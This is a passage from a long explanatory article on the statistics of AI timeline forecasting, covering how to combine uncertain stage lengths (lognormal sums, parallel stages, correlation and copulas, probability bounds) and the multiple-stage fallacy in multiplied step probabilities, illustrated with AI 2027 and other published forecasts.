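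| The exact projects of an AI company | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
| 30 times as many agents as human engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Anything else | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |

Lifland and Jurkovic calculated the first gap from the time horizon needed and its doubling time. For the other six gaps, the model used lognormal distributions built from the two ends of each range, and most of the ranges were rough guesses. For the larger files, Lifland estimated that the extra code equaled two doublings of about three months each. He cut the resulting six months to three, then divided and multiplied that by six to get a range of 0.5 to 18 months.

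Building each distribution from the ends of its range reproduces Lifland's medians but not all of FutureSearch's. For work without ready-made tests, a lognormal built from FutureSearch's range of 1.7 to 58 months has a median of 9.9 months, but FutureSearch's stated median was 18.3. Across the six gaps, FutureSearch's stated medians add up to 62 months, while those calculated from the ranges add up to 46. If the simulation treated FutureSearch's ranges as described, it used a shorter path than FutureSearch's stated medians suggest.

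Now suppose that someone wants a single figure for Lifland's six lognormal gaps and adds up his "best guesses". The answer depends enormously on what a best guess is:

| What one adds for each gap | Total in months |
|---|---|
| Most likely length | 4 |
| Median | 25 |
| Mean | 68 |

Only the last figure is a correct statement about the total, namely its mean. If the gaps were independent, the median total would be about 44 months, and the chance of crossing all six within 25 months would be only about one in five. A plan based on the sum of the medians would therefore usually run late, even if every range was perfectly calibrated. (The actual model made the gaps tend to be long or short together, which changes these figures.)

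titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, made this kind of calculation. titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, added the six medians to get 24.5 months, but suspected in a footnote that the lognormal distributions might affect the result. A later note in the same article confirms it: the median of a sum of two lognormals is larger than the sum of their medians. Lifland and Jurkovic's simulation avoided the problem, because it added one draw for each gap in every run and took the median only at the end.

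Adding the lower ends of Lifland's six ranges gives 4 months, and adding the upper ends gives 151 months (about 12.6 years). If the gaps are independent, the correct 80% interval for the total is roughly 18 months to 11 years. The lower sum is far too short, because the total would be that small only if all six gaps were very short at once. The upper sum is too long by only a year or two, because with tails this long a single enormous gap can make the total enormous. With bell curves, the errors at the two ends would be equal.

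The gaps for vague instructions and for cost and speed account for about 62% of the mean total and 88% of the variance, so better estimates of how quickly AI learns to handle several projects at once would barely narrow the forecast. FutureSearch's main disagreement was also over one of these two gaps. Dan Schwarz, writing about the company's forecast in *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 - Not So Fast* (2025), called work without feedback "our biggest crux". He argued that if a task takes a human six months, producing training examples or checking the AI's results could take about as long, and that it is hard to see how developers could go much faster.

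A sum can also leave out stages, which makes it too short because no gap can have a negative length. *Comments on AI 2027*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so they discover new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. One of the scenario's authors replied that it had generally been clearer with earlier benchmarks that solving them would fall far short of superhuman coding, but agreed that the pattern deserved attention. The "anything else" row was meant to cover such surprises. Lifland's estimate for it had a median of 5.5 months and a mean of 13 months, which is a modest allowance if the past pattern continues.

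### From months of progress to calendar time

The total is still in months of progress at the 2024 pace. Lifland and Jurkovic expected AI to speed up the research on the way, so they converted it into calendar time in each simulation run:

1. Draw a date for the saturation of RE-Bench.
2. Draw a length for every gap and add them.
3. Move forward day by day, with progress getting faster as AI covers more of the total distance.
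4. If 2029 arrives without a superhuman coder, roughly halve the human-driven pace from then on.
5. Subtract the lead that companies' internal models have over their public ones, which the authors put at 0.25 to 6 months.

When AI saturated RE-Bench, algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than more computing power, would be about 17% faster than in 2024. Lifland's median estimate for when the superhuman coder arrived was 8.5 times the 2024 pace. The forecast counted algorithms as half of all progress and computing power as the other half, which AI would not speed up. Total progress would therefore run at about 1.09 times the 2024 pace when RE-Bench was saturated and 4.75 times when the superhuman coder arrived.

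With these values and no slowdown, 60 months of progress take just over three years. The first 30 months of progress take about 24 calendar months, and the last 30 take a little over 12. If each gap were converted to calendar time at the pace of progress at that point, a gap near the end of the chain would therefore delay the superhuman coder much less than an equally large gap at the beginning. The pace depends on the share of the whole distance AI has already covered, so the gaps have to be added before they are converted.

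Removing the speed-up made Lifland's median four years later, by titotal's reading of the model's graphs, though the coding error mentioned earlier had exaggerated the effect. The slowdown from 2029 delays the dates and mainly stretches the late tail, because runs that still have several large gaps left by then must cross most of them at the slower pace. Runs that are nearly finished lose little time.

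The resulting median arrival dates for the superhuman coder were December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and January 2032 for FutureSearch. Lifland's most likely year was 2027, and Jurkovic's 80% interval ended in 2044.

Schwarz explained FutureSearch's later date by listing four gaps where its medians were 8, 14, 7 and 10 months longer than the average of Lifland's and Jurkovic's. These differences add up to 39 months, and FutureSearch's median date was 37 months after Lifland's, but the match is mostly luck. The 39 months come from adding medians and measure progress, which would take less calendar time. They also leave out the time-horizon gap, which FutureSearch thought would be shorter.

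### If the stages run in parallel

All of these sums assume that one stage starts when the previous one ends. If two stages start together and both have to finish, the total time is the length of the longer one. In the example with stages of 1, 3 or 12 years, the nine totals become 1, 3, 3, 3, 12, 12, 12, 12 and 12:

| | In sequence | In parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 13 years | 12 years |
| Mean | 10.7 years | 7.8 years |
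| Chance of finishing within 3 years | 11% | 44% |
| Longest possible time | 24 years | 12 years |

The medians are close because a single 12-year stage accounts for most of the total time whether the stages run in sequence or in parallel. The largest difference is at the early end, where finishing within three years is four times as likely in parallel. The choice would matter more for the median if both stages were certain to take 3 years, since the total would be 6 years in sequence and 3 in parallel.

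Running stages in parallel does not make long delays unlikely. If the stages are independent, the chance that all have finished by a given date is the product of each stage's chance of finishing by then. With six parallel stages, each equally likely to take 1, 3 or 12 years, there is a 91% chance that at least one takes 12 years, in which case the whole project does too. The same six stages would take 32 years on average if done in sequence.

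If Lifland's six lognormal gaps were independent and ran in parallel, the median time to cross them all would be about 23 months. This is close to the 25 months from adding his medians, so adding best guesses for sequential stages may give roughly the right answer for the same stages run in parallel. But Lifland estimated each gap assuming that AI had already crossed the earlier ones, so starting them all at once would presumably make each of the later gaps longer.

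### In sequence or in parallel?

Lifland and Jurkovic defined each milestone to be strictly harder than the last, which guarantees their order. But this doesn't establish how much work on a later requirement can happen before AI meets the earlier one. Schwarz noted in his post that the gaps "can be achieved sequentially or in parallel".

The estimates already assumed a lot of parallel progress. Lifland thought that learning to do massive coding projects would take AI 50–90% of the way to handling vague instructions, so he counted only the remaining 10–50%. Jurkovic assumed it would take AI about halfway. Both expected the gap for interacting projects to be small because it overlapped with earlier gaps.

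Adding such remainders is valid. If two stages start together, the total is the length of the first plus any time then left in the second. In the small example, the first stage takes 5.3 years on average and the remainder 2.4, which add up to the parallel mean of 7.8 (the difference is due to rounding). But the remainder depends on how long the first stage takes. After a 12-year first stage, nothing remains of the second, while after a 1-year first stage, there may be 11 years left. A model that draws remainders independently will produce too many cases in which the first stage and the remainder are both long.

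Some steps do have to wait for others. An automated coder can't speed up research until someone builds it, and much of the case for a fast takeoff depends on that speed-up. Cutting costs may not have to wait for a superhuman coder. Cost and speed came near the end of the chain because it seems natural that developers must build the coder before they can make it cheap, but Jurkovic thought it plausible that they would keep running costs low throughout. In that case, the first capable system might already be cheap enough.

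The parallel picture fits better when the missing pieces are separate abilities. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) uses a definition of AGI with ten broad abilities, on which GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. The gains came in several areas at once, including images, audio and mathematics. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to deal with nearly all the remaining weaknesses, but they thought continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training, needed a breakthrough. Both models scored zero on it.

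On this view, an AI system is arguably "only as strong as its weakest link", so AGI arrives when the slowest ability does. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. If he is right about the other abilities, these figures are mostly a forecast for continual learning. Adding a separate delay for each weakness would count the same years several times.

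The same reasoning can support much later dates. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists six problems, including continual learning, data efficiency and reliability, and claims that large language models have made no progress on any of them. Even if researchers worked on all six at once, AGI would not arrive until they had solved the hardest. If they had to solve one problem before starting the next, the times for those problems would add together.

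Parallel work also needs enough people and computing power. If two projects would each take three years with a company's whole supply of computing power, running them side by side on half the supply each could take six years, as long as doing one after the other. But large AI companies can work on several abilities at once, and one training run often improves many of them. A strict sum therefore seems too pessimistic for the abilities that lead up to an automated coder, unless the forecaster has already subtracted the overlap. It is more defensible for the gaps after that, to the extent that each new system does the research for the next.

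The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, which replaced benchmarks and gaps, combines the two arrangements. Coding ability and research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, improve side by side. Once coding is fully automatic, it speeds up the remaining research. The better AI's research taste is by then, the shorter the gap to a superhuman AI researcher. The length of this second stage therefore depends on what happened during the first, so the model cannot draw the two lengths independently.

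## How much depends on whether the stages move together?

The gaps in the AI 2027 forecast tended to be long or short together, which statisticians call positive dependence. With negative dependence, a long stage tends to come with a short one. Neither changes the mean of the total, but either can change all its percentiles.

### The two stages again

The two stages in the example each last 1, 3 or 12 years with equal probability. If they move together perfectly, they always last equally long, so the total is 2, 6 or 24 years. If they move in exactly opposite ways, a 1-year stage always comes with a 12-year one and a 3-year stage with another 3-year one, so the total is 6 or 13 years.

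| | Perfectly together | Independent | Perfectly opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean total | 10.7 years | 10.7 years | 10.7 years |
| Median total | 6 years | 13 years | 13 years |
| Chance of 2 years | 33% | 11% | 0% |
| Chance of 6 years or less | 67% | 44% | 33% |
| Chance of 24 years | 33% | 11% | 0% |

Positive dependence makes both extremes three times as likely as under independence. It also brings the median forward by seven years. When the stages are independent, five of the nine combinations include at least one 12-year stage. When they move together, the 12-year outcomes coincide, so they affect only a third of the cases, but in those cases both stages take 12 years.

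Even a weak link between the stages can shift the median. If the stages moved together perfectly in a quarter of cases and were independent in the rest, the chance of finishing within 6 years would already be 50%. The median jumps because each stage has only three possible lengths, and it would move gradually if the distributions were smooth.

When stages move together perfectly, their percentiles add, so the median total is the sum of the stage medians and the 90th percentile of the total is the sum of the stages' 90th percentiles. The shortcuts that fail for independent stages are therefore exact in this case.

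Lifland told the AXRP podcast that his medians for the automated coder and TED-AI were three years apart, but his median for the time between the two milestones was only about 1.25 years. He attributed the difference to the long tails of the two distributions he was adding. If his two stages moved together perfectly, the two figures would be equal, so his forecast must contain a good deal of independent variation.

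### Correlation and the width of the total

The usual measure of dependence is the correlation, written ρ (rho). It runs from −1 for perfect opposition along a straight line, through 0 for no linear relationship, to 1 for perfect agreement. For two stages with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂:

- variance of the total = σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂

For bell curves, half-widths of 80% intervals follow the same formula. Two stages that are uncertain by 5 and 3 years either way combine like this:

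| Correlation | Half-width of the total |
|---|---|
| −0.7 | 3.6 years |
| 0 | 5.8 years |
| 0.7 | 7.4 years |
| 1 | 8 years |

Correlation matters more as the number of stages grows, because every pair of stages adds a term to the variance of the total, and six stages have 15 pairs. When each of six stages is uncertain by 5 years either way, the total is uncertain by 12 years either way if the stages are independent, 17 years at a correlation of 0.2, and 26 years at 0.7. A correlation of 0.2 doubles the variance, even though it would be hard to notice in any data.

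Correlation between stages also limits how much their errors can cancel. With independent stages of equal size, splitting a forecast into more stages keeps reducing the total's uncertainty relative to its length. At a correlation of 0.7, the total's relative uncertainty never falls below about 84% of a single stage's, however many stages there are. A forecaster who divides the path to AGI into twenty steps and treats them as independent will get a narrow range mostly because of that assumption.

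### What holds whatever the dependence

Forecasters rarely know the correlation between the stages, but they can put bounds on the total without it. If the first stage lasts at most x years with probability a, and the second at most y years with probability b, then the probability that the total is at most x + y years lies between a + b − 1 and a + b, cut off at 0 and 1.

The total stays within x + y whenever both stages stay within their limits. The chance that at least one stage overruns is at most (1 − a) + (1 − b), so the chance that the total stays within x + y is at least a + b − 1. That chance is also at most a + b, because the total overruns if both stages do, and the chance that at least one stage stays within its limit is at most a + b.

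The chance that the total is no longer than the sum of the two 10th percentiles is at most 10% + 10% = 20%, and the chance that it is no longer than the sum of the two 90th percentiles is at least 80%. Adding the ends of two 80% intervals therefore guarantees only 60% coverage. The actual coverage is 80% if the stages move together perfectly and 93% if they are independent bell curves of equal width. Coverage would fall to 60% only under an odd pattern in which a very short first stage always comes with a second stage just above its 10th percentile, with similar pairings for a very short second stage and for very long stages. Adding the ends of two 90% intervals instead guarantees 80% coverage without assuming anything about dependence.

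Adding two medians guarantees nothing at all. With a and b at 50%, the bounds are 0% and 100%.

These bounds go back to Maurice Fréchet, who worked out the limits on the probability that two events both happen when one knows only the probability of each. Andrey Kolmogorov later asked for the best possible limits on the distribution of a sum, and G. D. Makarov published the answer in 1981. Makarov's bounds use the whole distribution of each stage. For any total, one tries every way of dividing it into x and y and keeps the tightest limits. In the small example, the chance of finishing within 6 years is between 33% and 67%, and the table above shows that perfect opposition and perfect agreement reach those two limits.

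The bounds are often loose for real forecasts. In the AXRP interview, Lifland put his 75th percentile for the automated coder in the late 2030s or perhaps 2040, and his 80th percentile for the time from there to superintelligence at about 10 years. However the two stages depend on each other, these figures imply at least a 55% chance of superintelligence by 2050. His median for superintelligence was 2036, so this bound is much weaker than his forecast. It is still a useful check, because accepting both figures while giving superintelligence a 40% chance by 2050 would be contradictory.

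The guarantee shrinks quickly with more stages. Adding the 90th percentiles of six stages gives a date by which the last milestone has at least a 40% chance of having arrived. One can't guarantee a higher probability without knowing something about how the stages depend on each other.

### How AI 2027 linked its gaps

Lifland and Jurkovic expected the gaps to be correlated because the difficulties of achieving the different capabilities probably are. They used a correlation of 0.7, which was presumably a judgement, like most of their other inputs. The method they describe in a footnote is known as a Gaussian copula. A copula is a rule for which percentiles of several quantities occur together, and it doesn't change the distribution the forecaster set for each quantity.

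One way to carry it out for a single simulation run is this:

1. Draw one random number from a standard bell curve for all the gaps to share, and another for each gap separately.
2. For each gap, compute z = √0.7 × shared number + √0.3 × own number. Any two of these z values then have a correlation of 0.7.
3. Convert each z into a percentile of the bell curve.
4. Look up that percentile in the gap's own distribution of lengths.
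5. Add the lengths.

Suppose the shared number is 1, which makes it a slow run. If the own number for the gap about vague instructions is 0.5, its z is 1.11, the 87th percentile. In Lifland's distribution for that gap, this is 34 months, compared with his median of 6. If the own number for the gap about cost and speed is −1, its z is 0.29, the 61st percentile, which is 11 months. This is above the gap's median of 7 months, despite its low own number, because the shared number is high.

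The correlation of 0.7 applies to the z values, not the lengths in months. The lengths of these two gaps have a correlation of about 0.44, because rare, very large values account for most of the variance of a lognormal and seldom occur in both gaps at once. Using 0.7 in the variance formula would overstate the spread.

The copula has a large effect on Lifland's six lognormal gaps, mostly at the early end (these are approximate figures, in months of progress at the 2024 pace):

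| | Independent | Copula with 0.7 | Perfectly together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 18 | 6 | 4 |
| Median | 44 | 30 | 25 |
| 90th percentile | 130 | 150 | 151 |
| Mean | 68 | 68 | 68 |

When the gaps move together, the 10th percentile falls to a third of its independent value, while the 90th rises by only about 15%. A low shared number can make all six gaps short at once, but the 90th percentile already depended mostly on single huge gaps. Adding Lifland's medians, which gives 25 months, is therefore a smaller mistake than it is with independent gaps. The chance of crossing all six gaps in that time rises from about 20% to more than 40%.

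Much of the probability that AI 2027's model gave to an early superhuman coder comes from its assumption that the gaps are correlated. With the same gap estimates but independent gaps, the model would have produced a noticeably later median and far fewer very early dates.

Gaussian copulas have a known weakness: the link between variables fades in the extremes. At a correlation of 0.7, if one gap is in the longest tenth of its distribution, a second gap is in its own longest tenth about 47% of the time. For the longest hundredth, the figure is 26%, and it keeps falling towards zero further out. A different rule, under which two gaps move together perfectly in 41% of runs and are independent in the rest, gives the same 47% for the longest tenth but 41% for the longest hundredth. The two rules would be hard to distinguish using ordinary data. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks used Gaussian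 copulas to price bundles of loans, and critics later blamed the method for understating how often many borrowers would default at once.

For AI milestones, the second rule better fits a world in which one missing idea might delay every stage. If AI needed a breakthrough in learning from experience before it could handle large codebases, vague instructions or several projects at once, those gaps would all be extremely long for the same reason. A forecaster who worries about that can use a copula with stronger links in the tails, such as one based on Student's *t* distribution, or simulate the breakthrough as a separate event whose late arrival lengthens every gap.

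### Where dependence comes from

A correlation like 0.7 summarizes causes that the model leaves out. When a model includes them, its outputs are correlated without anyone adding a correlation. A simple example is Thomas Kwa's model, published as METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Kwa draws his basic assumptions independently, but the dates of different levels of automation still move together.

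In his model, the share of AI research tasks that AI can automate follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) grows. One uncertain input sets how steep the curve is. Depending on that input, raising automation from 50% to 73% takes between a 4.5-fold and a 67-fold increase in effective compute.

At the growth rates Kwa assumes for January 2026, effective compute grows about 13-fold a year. If that rate stayed constant, the steep version of the curve would take 1.3 years to go from 50% to 90% automation and 1.4 years to go from 90% to 99%. The stretched version would take 3.6 and 3.9 years. The same input determines the length of both stages, so a run with a long first stage also has a long second stage. Drawing each stage independently from its own range would lose this link.

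Calendar time also links the stages. Lifland told AXRP that he expects growth in computing power and human labour to slow a lot in the 2030s. If an early stage runs late, the later stages fall into a period of slower growth and take longer, even if their difficulty is unrelated to that of the early stage. Lifland and Jurkovic's slowdown from 2029 has the same effect.

Dependence can also come from what forecasters don't know. In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, Halstead mentions preliminary results in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on a set of checkable tasks. He took this as a reason to expect the automated coder sooner, because if human-level research taste is near, human-level coding probably is too. Lifland drew on related work when he raised his estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, which implies a faster takeoff. The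 same kind of evidence can therefore lead forecasters to expect both an earlier first milestone and a shorter stage after it.

These ranges leave out some events that could delay every stage at once, such as a war or a strict treaty. Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast assumed no major catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown and no serious disruption to supply chains, and the AI Futures Project's August 2026 figures also exclude slowdowns. A forecast without these assumptions should therefore have later dates and stronger positive dependence between its stages.

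The lengths of the stages can also be negatively dependent when abilities improve side by side, so that a longer early stage tends to mean a shorter later one. In the AI Futures Project's model, research taste keeps improving while coding is delayed. If an automated coder arrives late only because coding turned out to be unusually hard, most of the other work could already be done by then.

### Does an early start mean a fast takeoff?

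People have argued most about the dependence between when takeoff begins and how long it lasts. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, takeoff tends to be faster when it begins earlier. The group measures how strongly a takeoff accelerates with a ratio, *b*, which is the time each doubling of AI's research speed-up takes divided by the time the previous doubling took. For this measure, the group assumes that research is fully automated and that only research taste improves. If *b* is below 1, each doubling is quicker than the last.

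The value of *b* was about 0.7 in AI 2027's takeoff model and is 1.2 in the median case of the December 2025 model. If the first doubling took six months, five doublings would take about 17 months with *b* at 0.7 and 45 months with *b* at 1.2.

With Lifland's inputs, *b* is below 0.7 in 17% of all simulation runs and in 35% of the runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. By Bayes' rule, a run with such an aggressive takeoff is about twice as likely as an average run to reach a superhuman coder in 2027. The link is far from perfect, since 65% of the early runs have a less aggressive takeoff than AI 2027's. The length of takeoff also depends on growth in computing power and other factors, so these percentages describe only *b*.

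The group gives two reasons for the link. Some inputs increase the effect of automation both before and after the superhuman coder, as in Kwa's model. The group also built in a correlation between how quickly AI improves at coding and at research taste. The jump from 17% to 35% is therefore partly a result of that assumption, so citing it as evidence that early arrival and fast takeoff go together would be circular.

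Kokotajlo was not sure the model had this right. Part of him thought that if the milestone came late, takeoff should be extremely fast. Vast amounts of computing power would have piled up by then, and the first methods to succeed would probably use it inefficiently. AI researchers could then make rapid progress by finding more efficient methods to run on existing hardware.

The disagreement is partly about whether the amount of computing power matters more than its growth rate. On Kwa's assumed path, which resembles the AI Futures Project's after 2030, computing power would reach about 28 times its 2030 level by 2035 and more than 500 times that level by 2040. Its growth would slow over those ten years from doubling annually to about 1.7-fold a year. A takeoff that began in 2040 would therefore start with far more hardware than one that began in 2030, but its hardware would grow by a smaller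 percentage each year.

A later start comes with more hardware, but not all of it is spare capacity. If the automated coder arrives in 2040, that is probably because automating coding took more computing power than people had hoped, or because better algorithms were harder to find. The same difficulty could slow the research that follows. Kokotajlo's argument works best if the delay came from a missing idea that, once found, lets researchers make good use of all the accumulated hardware.

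One of Kwa's results gives his argument some support. According to METR, computing power per coder, counting both humans and AIs, is much lower than today if AI research is almost fully automated around 2030, but about the same as today if this happens around 2035. A shortage of computing power for experiments is one of the main things that slow takeoff in the AI Futures Project's model, so a takeoff that starts later might be slowed less. But Kwa's model leaves out superhuman research taste and does not try to forecast takeoff.

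The disagreement is also partly about what "takeoff" means. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) measures takeoff from an earlier point, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks. His best guess is that AGI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as that level of automation. He also finds that timelines get shorter when he counts the work done by AI systems before AGI. For a given difficulty of AGI, a wider gap between the two points means that useful AI arrives earlier and helps with the research, so a gradual takeoff should make AGI arrive sooner.

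*Gradual take-off implies shorter timelines*, a forum post, makes this claim for every fixed level of difficulty. It also points out that someone can expect a sudden takeoff soon without contradiction if they think explosive growth needs only a low level of capability. AI would then reach that level before it was useful enough to spread through the economy.

Uncertainty about the difficulty of AGI can therefore reverse the relationship. Suppose AGI is equally likely to be easy or hard, and arrives after these numbers of years:

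| | Gradual takeoff | Sudden takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is easy | 4 years | 6 years |
| AGI is hard | 14 years | 20 years |

In both rows, gradual takeoff goes with earlier arrival. But suppose takeoff is sudden in 80% of the easy cases and gradual in 80% of the hard ones. The average wait is then 12 years when takeoff is gradual and 8.8 years when it is sudden. Forecasters don't know how hard AGI is, which favours associating early arrival with sudden takeoff, even though the association would reverse if they knew.

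Davidson starts takeoff at the 20% level, which adds a simpler reason. If AI has not yet reached that level, takeoff cannot last longer than the wait for AGI. If AGI arrives in three years, takeoff can last at most three years, while an arrival in thirty years allows a slow or fast takeoff. This limit does not apply to takeoff measured from the automated coder to superintelligence, because superintelligence could come decades after the coder even if the coder arrives next year.

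For the date of superintelligence, the sign of the link works as it did in the small example. Suppose the automated coder arrives in 2, 5 or 15 years and takeoff lasts 0.5, 2 or 8 years, all with equal probability:

| | Early coder, fast takeoff | No link | Early coder, slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median wait for superintelligence | 7 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| Chance within 5 years | 33% | 22% | 0% |
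| Chance of more than 20 years | 33% | 11% | 0% |

The mean is 10.8 years in all three columns. If early coders bring fast takeoffs, superintelligence is more likely to come very soon or very late. If Kokotajlo's counter-argument is right and late coders bring short takeoffs, the date of superintelligence is more predictable, because the late start and the short takeoff partly cancel out. An early coder would then also give people more time before superintelligence.

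The effect of the correlation's sign depends on the widths of the two intervals. If the coder's date is uncertain by 10 years either way and takeoff by only 2, changing the correlation from −0.5 to 0.5 widens the total from 9.2 to 11.1 years either way, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. The sign matters more if the takeoff forecast has a tail as long as Lifland's. Even when the sign hardly changes the forecast date of superintelligence, it affects how long a takeoff to expect if the coder arrives soon.

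Whether the stages move together also affects what happens when a forecaster corrects a model. To combine his later dates for the automated coder with the model's takeoffs, Halstead gave more weight to whole simulation runs in which the coder arrives late. Each run keeps its own takeoff, so if late runs have slow takeoffs, his change also makes slow takeoffs more common. He limited this effect with a separate correction for automated hardware research, which the model omits. In each run, he capped the time from the automated coder to TED-AI at two, five or ten years or left it uncapped, with equal probability. The correction therefore shortens half of all eight-year takeoffs.

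## Does multiplying many steps make AGI look too unlikely?

Some forecasters choose a deadline, list everything that has to happen before it, give each step a probability and multiply the probabilities, rather than estimating how long each stage will take. A long list nearly always produces a small number. Whether that number is too small depends largely on how the forecaster estimated the later steps.

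### The chain rule

The chain rule gives the probability that several things all happen:

- P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Here "B given A" means B in the cases where A has happened. Each further step adds one more factor, the probability of that step given that all the earlier ones succeeded. The rule is exact however closely the steps are connected. Multiplying the ordinary probabilities, P(A) × P(B) × P(C), is a shortcut that works for independent steps. If success at one step makes the others more likely, the shortcut gives too low a probability.

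### Ten steps to 2043

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) applies the chain rule to ten steps. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders wrote it for a contest run by the foundation Open Philanthropy, which defined AGI roughly as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They called this "transformative AGI".

| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
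| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and produce them in bulk | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not | 90% | 0.7% |
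| Wars do not | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% | 0.4% |

The last five steps allow for wars and other disasters that do not delay transformative AGI past the deadline. For example, the authors put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40%, but the chance of a war causing that much delay at 30%.

No single step explains the low total. If running costs below $25 an hour were certain, the total would still be only 2.5%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invited readers to put in their own numbers and predicted that few would get above 10%. Reaching 10% would take an average of 79% per step, compared with 58% in their own estimates (both are geometric averages, because the probabilities are multiplied).

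The forecast is about transformative AGI, but it is easy to misread as a claim about AGI in a looser sense. In the online discussion of the paper, Sanders wrote that AGI by 2043 was much more likely than transformative AGI by 2043, because the first AGIs might be expensive and uneven. Someone worried about an AI that could overpower humanity might not care whether it is cheap or has good robots. Leaving out those two steps raises the total to about 4%, and leaving out chips and power as well raises it to 9%. Extending the deadline makes an even bigger difference, as the authors gave transformative AGI a 41% chance by 2100, a hundred times their figure for 2043.

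### The multiple-stage fallacy

Several readers objected that the paper committed the "multiple-stage fallacy". The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the name in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, which criticised a political forecast. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver had given Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump needed to get through and gave each a 50% chance.

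By March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, but prediction market prices implied about 75%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, another version of the argument, concedes that a low forecast in advance may have been reasonable. The more likely mistake was to keep each of the last two stages at 50% even if Trump had passed the first four. The comparison is a little unfair, because market prices also reflected how he had won and who was still running against him. Even so, a candidate who has passed four such stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought.

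Yudkowsky describes three errors that tend to occur together:

- **Probabilities that are not conditional.** Even forecasters who know the chain rule may adjust too little, because imagining a surprising success changes their minds less than seeing one.
- **Missing alternatives.** There may be another way to reach a stage, so that some of the listed steps are unnecessary.
- **Middling numbers.** People are reluctant to give probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so a long enough list can make anything look unlikely.

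The last error grows quickly with the number of steps. Saying 90% when 98% would be right hardly matters for a single step, but over ten steps it lowers the combined probability from 82% to 35%. People who have read about the dangers of overconfidence may be especially prone to this error, since ten probabilities of 98% in a row look reckless.

The method understates the probability of any outcome that depends on many steps, including bad ones. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the case for an AI catastrophe into six premises and estimated the risk by 2070 at about 5%. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, agreed that the risk was at least that high but thought the estimate much too low. Six equal probabilities that multiply to 5% are each about 61%. If each were 80%, the product would be about 26%,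 so moderate disagreements about each premise can add up to a large disagreement about the conclusion.

Yudkowsky had also attacked Jeff Kaufman's list of things that could go wrong with cryonics. Kaufman defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), but wrote that it would take many more examples to tell whether it helps or hurts in general. One example in its favour was the conversion funnel, which businesses use to estimate how many people will complete a process such as buying something online. Estimating each step separately works much better there than guessing the overall rate.

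A shop's funnel figures are conditional automatically, because the shop measures how many people pay only among those who have already filled a basket. AGI forecasters have no past cases in which the algorithms for AGI were invented, so they can't count how often enough chips were then built.

Listing the steps can still reveal requirements that people forget. The AI Futures Project's forecasts mostly assume there will be no wars or deliberate slowdowns, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had to put numbers on both. A list also limits the overall probability, because a product of probabilities can't be larger than its smallest factor. Anyone who accepts 16% for running costs, given the two steps before it, has to accept that all the steps together are at most 16% likely.

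### An easy world or a hard one

Suppose AGI needs ten steps and each has an 80% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%.

Now suppose instead that the world is equally likely to be easy or hard. In an easy world each step succeeds with a probability of 98%, and in a hard one with 62%. Within each world the steps are independent. A forecaster who doesn't know which world this is should still give every single step 80%, the average of the two. But the chance that all ten succeed is now

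- ½ × 0.98¹⁰ + ½ × 0.62¹⁰ = ½ × 81.7% + ½ × 0.8% = 41%

The two answers differ because each success is evidence that the world is easy. (Stage lengths that move together have a similar effect on sums.) The chain rule takes this evidence into account:

| Step | Chance that the world is easy, given the earlier successes | Chance that this step succeeds | Chance that all steps so far succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
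| 1st | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 2nd | 61% | 84% | 67% |
| 3rd | 71% | 88% | 59% |
| 5th | 86% | 93% | 50% |
| 10th | 98% | 97% | 41% |

For the second step, the calculation is 0.61 × 98% + 0.39 × 62% = 84%. Multiplying all ten conditional probabilities gives 41%, the same answer as averaging the two worlds. The chain rule therefore introduces no bias, however long the list is. The 11% comes from using the unconditional 80% for all ten steps.

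A small adjustment still leaves the product too low. If the forecaster raises the second step to 84% and keeps every later step there, the product is 17%, less than half the right answer. By the tenth step, the correct figure is 97%, which would sound overconfident to anyone who had not followed the calculation.

### Were the 2043 numbers conditional?

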